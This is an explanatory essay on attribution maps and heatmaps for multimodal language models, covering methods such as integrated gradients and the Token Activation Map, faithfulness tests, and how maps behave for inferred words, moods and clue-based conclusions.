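# Explaining AI outputs that rest on inference rather than on visible evidence

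## How attribution maps are made, and why a map always appears

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels or small square patches, and the software usually draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap, called an attribution map or saliency map. A radiologist can use one to check which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis, and developers use them to find out why a model went wrong. The technique developed alongside image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and a good map for the label "dog" highlights the dog in the picture.

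Researchers now apply the same technique to multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. Their answers include many things that nobody could point to in a photograph, such as a mood, the word "behind", a "no", or the name of a building's architect. The software draws a map for these too. Whether the map means anything depends on what the scores measure and how much of that information remains when the software converts them to colours.

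### How a multimodal model writes

A multimodal model produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector then converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words, so in most designs the image enters the model much as text does. The model uses the patches, the user's prompt and the answer so far to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

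So each word can come from the image, the prompt or the earlier words. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the image contributes. They took answers that models had given, replaced the image with a fully blurred copy, and recomputed the probability of every token in the original answer. For many tokens, the probability barely changed. When asked who had painted a picture, the open model LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci. With the picture blurred, words such as "was" and "by" kept almost the same probability, as did the name fragments "ardo" and "inci", because the start of a name largely determines the rest.

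Whole answers can behave this way. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions designed to require the image, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, that happened in only 3% of cases. The language prior is the usual name for what a model would write from the text and its training alone. Its strength varies greatly between models and between words.

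### Perceived, inferred, fabricated

An output is perceived when some region of the image depicts it, as with the answer "dog" for a picture of a dog. It is inferred when no region depicts it but clues in the picture, or knowledge from training, lead to it. It is fabricated when neither the picture nor that knowledge supports it. In the painting question, the answer "Leonardo da Vinci" is an inference from the look of the work and knowledge of art, since a painting does not show its painter's name unless it is signed. When Xing and colleagues gave the model only the blurred copy, it answered that the image was a painting by Vincent Van Gogh. That answer was a fabrication because nothing in the blur supported it.

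These labels are about support, which is a different matter from truth and also from cause. An inferred output can be perfectly true; most of what people find worth saying about a photograph goes beyond a list of its objects. And a fabricated output can have a visual cause. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, tested a model on pictures of land birds with artificial water backgrounds. The model called them waterbirds, and the authors' maps traced the error to the water. The label is wrong and the bird itself gives it no support, yet part of the image produced it. (One could also call this a bad inference from a real clue. The border is not sharp.)

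At best, an attribution map shows what caused an output. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that was asked what was in some dishes and listed noodles among other things. The heatmap for that word highlighted a region with nothing noodle-like in it, and the paper treats this as a diagnosis of error. But a person had to look at the region to make that diagnosis. When a word is inferred, we should expect the map to highlight a region that does not depict it.

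### The main families of method

Activation maps reuse the part of the model that scores words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own weights, which the model multiplies by its internal state to get the token's score, or logit. Class activation mapping, or CAM, multiplies the same weights by the features at each image patch and keeps the positive results. *Grad-CAM* (2016) generalised the idea with gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as a feature changes. It traces the gradient of a chosen output back to the last convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarse map, and its applications already included captions and questions about images. In the multimodal models that Li and colleagues examined, CAM and Grad-CAM are equivalent, because the gradient at that point equals the token's weights. Since every token has weights, the method can produce a map for "dog",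 for "the", and for words the model never wrote.

Attention maps are drawn from a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each position draws on every other. Transformers are the architecture behind nearly all language models. The weights are positive and add up to one, so some positions always receive weight. *AnswerMap* (2026) objects that a weight records how much the network read a position but isn't tied to the final answer, and that much of the weight falls on "sink" tokens irrelevant to the question. In the paper's test, models were asked to point at an object, and the attention map was scored on whether it was high at that point. The map from the best attention layer scored 0.38, below the chance level of 0.5.

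Removal methods change the image and record what happens to the output. Occlusion covers one cell at a time with grey, while *RISE* (2018) uses thousands of random masks. Neither needs access to the model's internals. Their weakness is that when two patches carry the same evidence, covering either one changes the output little, so both score low. *AnswerMap* reverses the procedure by showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking whether it contains the thing in question. This tests whether a strip is sufficient on its own, whereas occlusion tests whether a cell is necessary given the rest of the image.

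The last family of methods starts from a baseline, an uninformative input such as a black image, and divides the change in score between the baseline and the real input among the input's features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that fades the baseline into the real image along a straight line, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. The Shapley value method, borrowed from economics, switches features from their baseline values to their real ones one by one, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in score that switching it causes.

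Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a toy problem. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither number raises the output while the other is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that every method they survey builds in some choice about what counts as absence, what to compare with, or how to perturb the input.

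### Completeness, and what it leaves off the map

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both obey a rule called completeness. If f(x) is the model's score for the input x, f(x′) its score for the baseline x′, and aᵢ the attribution to part i, then

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

For integrated gradients, this follows from calculus, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. The method uses a baseline because blaming something for a result means comparing the result with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the case without it.

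With a classifier, subtracting the baseline's score changes the total very little. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with a near-zero score. A black image usually has one for a class such as "fireboat", so the attributions add up to almost the whole score of the image being explained, and a user can forget that the baseline exists. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the baseline as an input with a near-zero score.

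For a multimodal model this often fails. Blanking the image leaves the prompt and the earlier words in place, and they may be enough to make the next word likely. The word's score with the image blanked is f(x′). Under completeness, the patch attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the map leaves out that part of the score.

Suppose a model writes two words about an image of four patches. Both words have a logit of 5.0 with the image. With a blank image, the logit is 4.8 for word A and 1.0 for word B. A complete method must therefore divide 0.2 among the patches for word A and 4.0 for word B.

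| | Word A: contribution | Word A: colour value | Word B: contribution | Word B: colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Patch 2 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Patch 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Patch 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.20 | | 4.0 | |
| Logit on a blank image | 4.80 | | 1.0 | |

The colour values come from min-max scaling, a common last step before drawing. It subtracts the smallest score on the map from every score and divides the result by the difference between the largest and smallest scores. For patch 2 of word A, that is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.12 − 0.01), or 0.36. For patch 2 of word B, it is (1.0 − 0.2) / (2.4 − 0.2), which is also 0.36.

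Scaling makes the two heatmaps identical, although the image supplies 4% of word A's logit and 80% of word B's. These percentages are rough because logits have no natural zero. Odds are a more reliable measure. If the logits of all other words don't change, the image multiplies the odds of word A by about 1.2 and those of word B by about 55. Scaling is also why a map almost always appears. The brightest patch gets the value 1 however small its underlying score is, and the procedure fails only if all patches have exactly the same score.

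Several papers on image classifiers have encountered the scaling half of this problem. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) warns that separately scaled maps show every maximum in the same shade, even when the magnitudes differ drastically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which draws maps for concepts, found that scaling each image by itself substantially raised the activation on images that lacked the concept. The remedy in both cases is to put a whole set of maps on a common scale. Dividing everything in the example by 2.4, the largest contribution in either column, would leave word A's brightest patch at 0.05, nearly invisible.

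That helps, but the 4.8 is still missing. Li and colleagues partly show it by scaling the image patches together with the prompt and the earlier words, so when a word relies on text, the text appears strong and the picture faint. Cropping out the picture and printing it alone removes that comparison.

### How researchers test a map

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. A map that highlights a smiling face is a plausible explanation for the word "happy", but it would be just as plausible if the model had taken the word from the prompt.

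Plausibility is easy to measure by comparing the map with an outline that a person has drawn. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare the map with. The standard substitutes are the deletion and insertion tests from *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the output. If the highest-ranked pixels matter to the output, the probability drops steeply and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise steeply.

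*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the deletion test favours sharp maps and the insertion test favours spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the test images stay closer to the original. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier worried that a score may fall simply because an image with parts removed is unlike anything in the network's training data. Li and colleagues reject removal tests for multimodal models. They argue that masking the image changes the words the model produces, which leaves no fixed output whose confidence can be tracked, so they rely on plausibility instead. This rejection is premature, because Xing and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the original answer fixed and measuring its probability under each altered image.

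Their version of the test has the same blind spot. To compare models fairly, they rescale each curve by the scores on the original and the baseline image. If the four patches are again removed in order of brightness, and their contributions simply add up, word A's logit goes from 5.0 to 4.88, 4.83, 4.81 and 4.8, and word B's from 5.0 to 2.6, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0. Rescaled so that the original image counts as 1 and the blank one as 0, both sequences become 1, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05, 0. The two maps therefore get the same score, even though word A's logit hardly depends on the image. Xing and colleagues avoid this problem by first removing questions whose answers hardly depend on the image, which leaves only 35% of the MMVP questions. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a user with one answer and one heatmap has no such filter.

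When researchers test faithfulness, familiar methods tend to perform poorly. *AnswerMap* greyed out the top eighth of the cells on each map and asked the question again. On questions about text in images, this changed 53% of correct answers for its own maps, 49% for occlusion and 19% for the best attention layer, compared with 8% for cells picked at random.

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, keeping only questions where digitally removing a finding from the area an expert had marked flipped the model's correct answer, while editing the rest of the X-ray did not. Very few questions passed (2.3% for one general-purpose model), and on these, none of 11 existing attribution methods reliably found the marked area. On one dataset, integrated gradients overlapped with it by 12%, while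 the best method reached 39% by highlighting nearly everything. These were perceived findings with known locations in the image, which should be the easy case for a map.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because each test relies on its own assumptions and results change with the task and the model.

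### What no complete and linear map can settle

The problem is partly mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are both complete, in the sense above, and linear. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most popular form of Shapley values, have both properties.

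People usually want to learn from a map whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if part of the input changed slightly. Completeness doesn't answer this, as a model with a single input shows. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, and the model's scores at those points are 0 and 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1. One model's score might climb steadily from 0 to 1, while another's might climb to 1.5 at the halfway point and then fall to 1. Both models get the same attribution, but a slightly larger input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

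The theorem extends this to any number of features. It covers any rule that uses only the attributions to choose between any two rival descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. Such a rule has a worst-case chance of being right under each description, and the two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the output ignores the feature.

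The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, while purely linear models do not, and their attributions are reliable. The theorem also does not cover attention, CAM or occlusion, which are not complete in general. This is not a reason to prefer them, because they lack the guarantee that completeness gives.

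A worst-case theorem might not apply to the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which is harder than using patches.

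In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) have since given a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. Finding out whether a word depends on the image at all takes only two, one with the picture and one with a blank in its place. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to exactly the difference between these two outputs, but min-max scaling discards that sum.

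## A caption word by word: function words, styles and moods

The caption "a man is riding a horse through a gloomy street" contains words for things shown in the picture, words that grammar requires, and at least one word, "gloomy", that nobody could outline. The Token Activation Map (TAM), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, draws a separate heatmap for each word. Li and colleagues, who developed TAM and traced the waterbird error to the water, also devised a test for words that should have an empty map, such as "the" and "and".

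### How the Token Activation Map is built

TAM begins with an ordinary class activation map, which it takes from the patches after the last layer of the language model:

A(j) = max(0, Fⱼ · w)

Here Fⱼ is the final state of patch j, w holds the token's weights, and A(j) is the brightness of patch j. The product is the logit the token would get if the model had to write its next word directly after that patch. Researchers call this a logit lens, and *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes TAM in those terms.

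A logit lens has a limitation that is easy to miss. The model processes its input in order, and the image normally comes before the question, so the patch states cannot contain anything from the question or the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) makes this point about logit-lens readings of images in general. The raw map for "fork" is therefore the same whatever the user asked and whatever the model has written so far. Nor does any later step of the computation use the final state of a patch, because the words draw on the patches through earlier layers. The raw map shows which patches resemble the word by the model's own standards, which is only indirect evidence of what caused the word. (*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) likewise objects that TAM relies on activations rather than on causal relationships.)

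Raw maps are also messy. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. They describe this overlap as interference from words written earlier. Those words cannot reach the patches, so it is more likely that related words have similar weights and therefore pick out similar patches. In another example, the maps for "with" and for the full stop were brighter than those for the objects. This is likely because, as *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports, many patches in late layers decode as "a", "in" or a comma instead of the bench or refrigerator they depict.

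Their remedy is subtraction. TAM takes the raw maps of all the earlier words, in both the prompt and the answer, and averages them into an interference map:

E = (r₁A₁ + r₂A₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The relevance rₖ measures how closely the k-th earlier word relates to the current one. It comes from the same multiplication as before, applied to the state of a word instead of a patch. Earlier copies of the same token get a relevance of zero, so that a second "dog" does not erase itself. TAM then finds the scale s at which sE comes closest to the raw map, in the least-squares sense, and subtracts sE. The best scale is

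s = Σ A(j)E(j) / Σ E(j)².

Suppose an image has four patches, the interference map (mostly from "plate") is 4, 2, 0, 0, and the raw map for "fork" is 3, 2, 0, 4. Then s is (12 + 4) / (16 + 4), or 0.8, and subtracting s times the interference map from the raw map leaves −0.2, 0.4, 0 and 4. This removes most of the signal from "plate" and keeps the signal from "fork". If the raw map for "the" is 2, 1, 0, 0, then s is 0.5 and the subtraction leaves 0 in every patch.

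The last step removes noise. Stray bright patches tend to appear alone or in clusters of up to five, so TAM slides a window of three by three patches over the map, sorts the nine values inside it and replaces them with a weighted sum. The median counts most in this sum, and values ranked near it count less. The more the nine values vary relative to their mean, the more weight the values other than the median get. Li and colleagues call this a rank Gaussian filter. In their comparison, an ordinary median filter lost weak but genuine responses, and an ordinary Gaussian filter kept too much noise. After filtering, TAM sets negative values to zero.

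The subtraction can hide the evidence for words that the model infers. Suppose a caption mentions a smiling child and later calls the scene "happy", and the evidence for "happy" is the same face. The raw map for "happy" might be 5, 3, 1, 1, with the face in the first two patches, and the earlier words might again give an interference map of 4, 2, 0, 0. With s now 1.3, the subtraction leaves −0.2, 0.4, 1 and 1. The face is now dark, and the background is the brightest part of the map. So a dark patch can mean that the patch does not match the word, or that an earlier word matched it too. *SPD-Faith Bench* treats low activation across the whole map as a sign that the model is relying on language priors, but that conclusion is too quick because earlier words may have matched the same patches.

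### The test on function words

Li and colleagues score the map for a noun by comparing it with an outline of the object. Otsu's method, a standard algorithm, picks the threshold that best separates the map's bright patches from its dark ones. Obj-IoU is the area the bright region and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 100%.

For function words, the test defines the right answer as an empty map, and Func-IoU is the percentage of the map that is dark. The result depends heavily on the threshold that separates bright from dark. If Otsu's method set a separate threshold for "the", it would find a bright part in even the faintest map. Li and colleagues instead use the average threshold of the nouns in the same image, so a patch counts as bright for "the" only if it is bright enough to count for an object. This puts the words on one scale,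 which min-max scaling each map separately does not.

These are the results for captions that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, wrote for 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection:

| Method | Obj-IoU (%) | Func-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (here the same as the raw map) | 21.23 | 51.93 |
| Raw map with subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 |
| Raw map with filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 |
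| TAM (subtraction and filter) | 27.37 | 68.44 |
| Attention-Rollout | 5.74 | 96.5 |

With Grad-CAM, nearly half of the average map for a function word is as bright as an object, so such a map can't be used to tell the two apart. Attention-Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, leaves function words almost completely dark, but it leaves nearly everything else dark too and barely finds the objects. Entirely black maps would score 0 for objects and 100 for function words. TAM does better than Grad-CAM on both measures, but almost a third of the area of its function-word maps still passes the threshold for objects. On two other datasets, for which the model wrote longer descriptions, TAM's Func-IoU reached 89% and 93%, perhaps because more earlier words were available to subtract.

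In the middle rows, subtraction raises Func-IoU by 17 points, while the filter alone lowers it by about 9. So function words go dark mainly because TAM removes whatever they share with earlier words. TAM never measures whether the image made them more likely.

### Which words owe nothing to the image?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that both scores measure plausibility, and the list of function words shows how much the test relies on assumptions. The list is defined by part of speech. It includes determiners, conjunctions, pronouns and modal verbs, which are supposed to have empty maps, and omits prepositions and numbers because they convey location and quantity. "Is", one of the paper's own examples, seems to escape the test, since taggers label it a verb and the list includes no ordinary verbs. Pronouns are on the list, although a model that writes "her" rather than "his" has presumably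 based that choice on the picture.

Blocking experiments can check such presumptions. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) stopped the words in a model's context from attending to the image in a run of nine layers, and measured how far the probability of each caption word fell. For LLaVA-1.5, it fell by 10% for "a", 6% for "his" and 2% for "of", but by 70% for "another" and 82% for "that". For Qwen2.5-VL, it fell by 55% for "another". This makes sense, because whether to write "another man" depends on how many men are in the picture. Yet "another" is a determiner, so Func-IoU rewards an empty map for it. Obj-IoU has the opposite problem. It rewards a bright region for any noun with an outline, including "food", whose probability fell by only 1% because LLaVA-1.5 usually writes it in stock phrases such as "a plate of food".

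Saporita and colleagues conclude that structural words do not rely on visual information. "Another" and "that" count against this as a general rule. The small falls are not conclusive either, because the position that produces the next word could still attend to the image directly in this experiment. The model may have chosen "his" over "her" that way.

Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024), in *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, approached the question from linguistics. They define the groundedness of a word as

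log p(word | image, earlier words) − log p(word | earlier words),

which is how much less surprising the word becomes once the image is known. A captioning model supplies the first probability. The second comes from a text-only version that they trained on the same captions, so that the difference reflects the image and not familiarity with captions. Across 30 languages, nouns scored higher than adjectives and adjectives higher than verbs, with function words below them. But nearly every class of function word still scored significantly above zero. Conjunctions were the exception, since they did not do so consistently. So "and" is a reasonable example of a word that owes nothing to the image, and "the" is a doubtful one.

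An image can also make a word less likely. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) compares each token's probability under the original image and a noisy copy. It labels a token image-negative if the noise makes the token clearly more likely. A map that keeps only positive activations cannot show this kind of dependence.

Func-IoU would come closer to testing faithfulness if it used measurements of how much each word depends on the image instead of a list of word classes. The blurred-image comparison by Xing and colleagues already ranks the words of an answer this way. The lowest-ranked words should have dark maps, whatever their part of speech.

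### Styles, moods and names in 1,000 paintings

Descriptions of art often include words like "gloomy". For *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-2B to describe the content and style of each of the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt. A second language model, which saw only the text, picked out 12,878 phrases and sorted them into five types. For each phrase, the researchers averaged the TAM maps of its tokens and measured how spread out the averaged map was.

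Their main measure is normalised entropy. If pⱼ is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on patch j, and N is the number of patches, then

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log N.

H is 0 when all the brightness is on one patch and 1 when every patch is equally bright.

| Type of phrase | Phrases | Mean entropy | Brightness in the top tenth of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named figure ("Madonna") | 197 | 0.949 | 31.2% |
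| Object ("woman") | 6,241 | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| Artist, title or date | 726 | 0.960 | 28.2% |
| Style ("loose brushwork") | 3,542 | 0.965 | 26.4% |
| Mood ("serene") | 2,172 | 0.968 | 25.9% |

The order is what one would expect, with visible things at the concentrated end and moods at the diffuse end. Phrase length alone could have produced this order, because the types differ in length and averaging more maps spreads the brightness. Fanelli and colleagues therefore compared phrases of the same length. The order held at every length, including single tokens, where nothing is averaged. Differences between the types also remained when they compared phrases about the same painting.

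The effect is real, then, but very small. The five means span only 0.019, while the standard deviation within each type is between 0.018 and 0.026. On a grid of 1,000 patches (the study's grids had between 256 and 1,280), the average entropy for visible objects, 0.953, is equivalent to spreading the brightness evenly over about 720 patches, so even these maps are diffuse. An entropy of 0.968 is equivalent to about 800 patches. With almost 13,000 phrases, that difference is easy to detect statistically, but nobody could tell from the spread of a single map whether the phrase named a visible object or a mood.

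A concentrated map can still be inaccurate. Fanelli and colleagues compared the maps with regions found by SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names. Where SAM 3 found anything, the average overlap was 23% for objects and 19% for named figures, even though named figures had the most concentrated maps. For "Jesus Christ" in a pietà, SAM 3 outlined the figure cleanly, while TAM highlighted only the centre of the scene.

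Many descriptions also named the artist or gave a title. A language model checked these names against WikiArt's records and marked about 82% of the artists correct, but only 28% of the titles. For Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass*, Qwen2-VL-2B named the right artist but gave the title as *Olympia*, another Manet painting. Neither the spread of the heatmap nor its total strength differed between right and wrong names, so these measures would not help a user spot such errors.

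Fanelli and colleagues also calculated what share of the evidence for each name came from the image rather than from the text written so far. The share averaged 0.93 for correct artists and 0.85 for wrong ones, but it was only a weak detector of errors. Its AUC was about 0.65, which means that a randomly chosen correct artist has a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal disappeared once the researchers measured each name against the average for its own painting, so it seems to reflect how closely the whole description kept to the image. They found no significant difference for titles.

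Fanelli and colleagues think these results hint that the model can recognise artists from the canvas and tends to invent titles from language priors. The claim about artists is plausible, though even when the model named the wrong artist, 85% of the evidence came from the image by this measure. When the model attributed a snow scene by Manet to Monet, the mistake may well have been visual. The claim about titles has less support, because finding no difference between right and wrong titles does not show where the wrong ones came from. *Olympia* also looks more like a bad inference from Manet's style than a title invented without regard to the painting.

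### What a diffuse map can mean

According to Fanelli and colleagues, phrases about style and mood draw on the whole canvas. This is one possible reading of a diffuse map, and often a natural one, because brushwork is visible everywhere in a painting and a dark palette can make an entire scene gloomy. But the phrase may instead depend on nothing in particular, and the map may show what was left after subtraction and filtering. The prompt asked about style, so the model would have written some phrase about style whatever the painting looked like.

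Entropy cannot distinguish between these cases because it uses each patch's share of the brightness and ignores the total. A map with a value of 5 in every patch and a map with 0.05 in every patch both have an entropy of 1. Adding the total back would help only a little, since in TAM it measures how well the patches match the word, and the model may have written the word for other reasons. Word order could also matter, because when a mood comes late in a description, TAM subtracts the bright patches of the main objects already named. The controls for phrase length and painting do not rule this out.

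An experiment on the model could show whether the mood phrase depends on the whole canvas, on nothing in particular, or on one face. One would hold the phrase fixed and measure its probability with the original painting, with the whole canvas blanked, and with each quarter blanked in turn. If the whole canvas matters, blanking all of it should lower the probability sharply, while blanking one quarter should have little effect because the other three carry the same evidence. If nothing in particular matters, even a blank canvas should make little difference. If the mood comes from one face, blanking the quarter with the face should cause most of the drop. Covering only small areas would not distinguish the first two cases, because the probability would change little in either. Substituting a painting with a different mood might work better than a blank, since a blank tests whether the model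 needs a painting at all, and the question is why it wrote "gloomy" and not "cheerful".

*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) makes a related measurement. It removes the image and measures how much the probabilities of all possible next words change, which also captures changes in what the model might have written instead. It then scores each word relative to the rest of the answer, which helps rank words but hides cases in which the whole answer barely depends on the image.

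A low score also does not show by itself that a word came from a language prior, because the earlier text may not have made the word likely either. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) gives an example from a story told in pictures. Seeing the image made the word "hut" much more predictable, while "bad" and "sleeping" remained fairly surprising.

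### When the image enters the sentence

Another way to find out which words depend on the image is to intervene while the model is writing. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) give the model a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle in text, so it needs the photograph for one answer and the text for the other. The model has to write "The fruit in the image is …", followed by "The answer to the math puzzle is …".

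The researchers measured attention from each new token to the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far, averaged it over all layers, and subtracted each source's usual level. In all four open models they tested, attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit. It was low to moderate during "The fruit in the image is" and dropped at the answer to the puzzle, where attention to the puzzle text peaked. When the instruction reversed the order of the two tasks, the order of the peaks also reversed.

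Two of the models also had a sink token, a formatting marker at the start of the input that received a large share of the raw attention (about 30% in one example). Blocking access to it slightly raised accuracy on the fruit, so blocking the image gives stronger evidence than raw attention does. With no intervention, each model named the fruit correctly about 65% of the time. Cutting off the image just as the model was writing the name, and also stopping earlier words from passing on what they had taken from it, lowered accuracy to between 15% and 37%. Doing the same while the model was writing "The fruit in the image is" left accuracy between 65% and 71%.

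Timing also mattered when Gupta and colleagues strengthened attention instead of blocking it. In a harder task, a model had to report where one object was relative to another in a picture, and then what a conflicting caption claimed. They boosted attention to the picture just as the model began to write the picture's relation, and to the caption just as it began to write the caption's. This raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the picture from 24% to 53%. Boosting attention to the picture throughout the answer lowered it to 15%.

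The blocked models did not simply stop at the missing word. They completed the sentence in four ways:

- LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest, often borrowed a noun from the puzzle. It reported that the fruit in the image was "money", "chairs" or "exit C".
- LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell back on common fruits. Of 179 photographs of strawberries, it labelled 104 as bananas and only 18 as strawberries.
- Qwen2.5-VL-7B often denied that there was a fruit, or even an image.
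- Both Qwen models sometimes recovered a few words later, when they could use the image again. One wrote that the fruit was "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which the automatic grader accepted.

Guesses that name a common fruit are the hardest to catch. For a photograph of a banana, "The fruit in the image is banana" is fluent, confident and true, even though the model had no access to the photograph when it generated the word "banana".

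An activation map would not reveal this. The block changes what information the words can get from the patches, but not the patches' own states. The raw map for "banana" multiplies the patches' final states by the weights for "banana", so it would be the same with or without the block. TAM's subtraction also uses the words' states, so the finished map could differ somewhat, but the procedure doesn't check whether the model could use the image when it wrote the word.

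## Conclusions drawn from clues, and pictures read as metaphors

Someone who sees a "20 mph" sign beside a road will probably assume the road is in a residential area, even if no houses are visible. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to the explanation that fits it best. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called Sherlock that records which part of a picture leads people to such a conclusion.

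### Finding the clue

For the Sherlock dataset, crowdworkers described three to five clues in each photograph or film still, drew a box around each clue, and wrote what they concluded from it. Wet pavement led to "it has rained recently", and smoke at an outdoor gathering led to "something is being grilled". The dataset contains 363,000 pairs of clue and conclusion for 103,000 images. The workers rated 31% of their conclusions as definite, 51% as likely and 18% as possible.

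The boxed area is a clue region, a part of the image from which someone draws a conclusion that the image doesn't depict. Hessel and colleagues tested whether models could pick the right conclusion for a clue region, find the clue region for a given conclusion, and rank plausible conclusions as people do. Their best model was a version of CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. Zhang, Ee and Fernando (2023) later improved on it in *RCA* by giving CLIP an enlarged copy of the clue region along with the full image.

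| Task | Chance | Hessel and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the annotator's conclusion from about 1,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 40% | not measured |
| Match an image's conclusions to the boxes people drew | 30% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Find the clue region among 100 automatically proposed boxes | 8% | 41% | 45% | not measured |
| Choose the more plausible of two conclusions | 50% | 64% | 66% | 71% |

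(The last row converts the published scores, which put chance at zero, back into ordinary accuracy.)

The matching task, which looks nearly solved, is easier than it sounds. A model that was given only the position and size of the boxes, with the picture replaced by a uniform colour, still scored 57%. When the model had to choose among 100 proposed boxes, accuracy fell by more than half.

Hessel and colleagues also hid parts of the image from a smaller version of CLIP. With everything visible, it ranked the right conclusion first 31% of the time. This fell to 19% when the clue region was hidden and to 25% when everything else was hidden, so the surroundings matter too. One annotator boxed a clue, described it as "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", and concluded that "this beach furniture does not get put inside at night". A language model given only that description suggested that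 the area was in disrepair, since the description doesn't mention a beach.

### Depicting a conclusion and supporting it

Suppose a model describes the road as "a road with a sign in a residential area". A good attribution map for "sign" highlights the sign, and a good map for "residential" may highlight exactly the same patches. The word "sign" names the object in those patches, but "residential" is a conclusion drawn from it with the help of a rule, such as "low speed limits usually mean that people live nearby". If the model uses this rule, the rule is somewhere in its weights. An attribution method divides credit among parts of the input, so it cannot show the rule.

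The same kind of clue can also support different conclusions under different rules. In Sherlock, nametags supported the conclusion "the people don't know each other" in one case and "she works here" in another. A heatmap that highlights a nametag would fit either conclusion.

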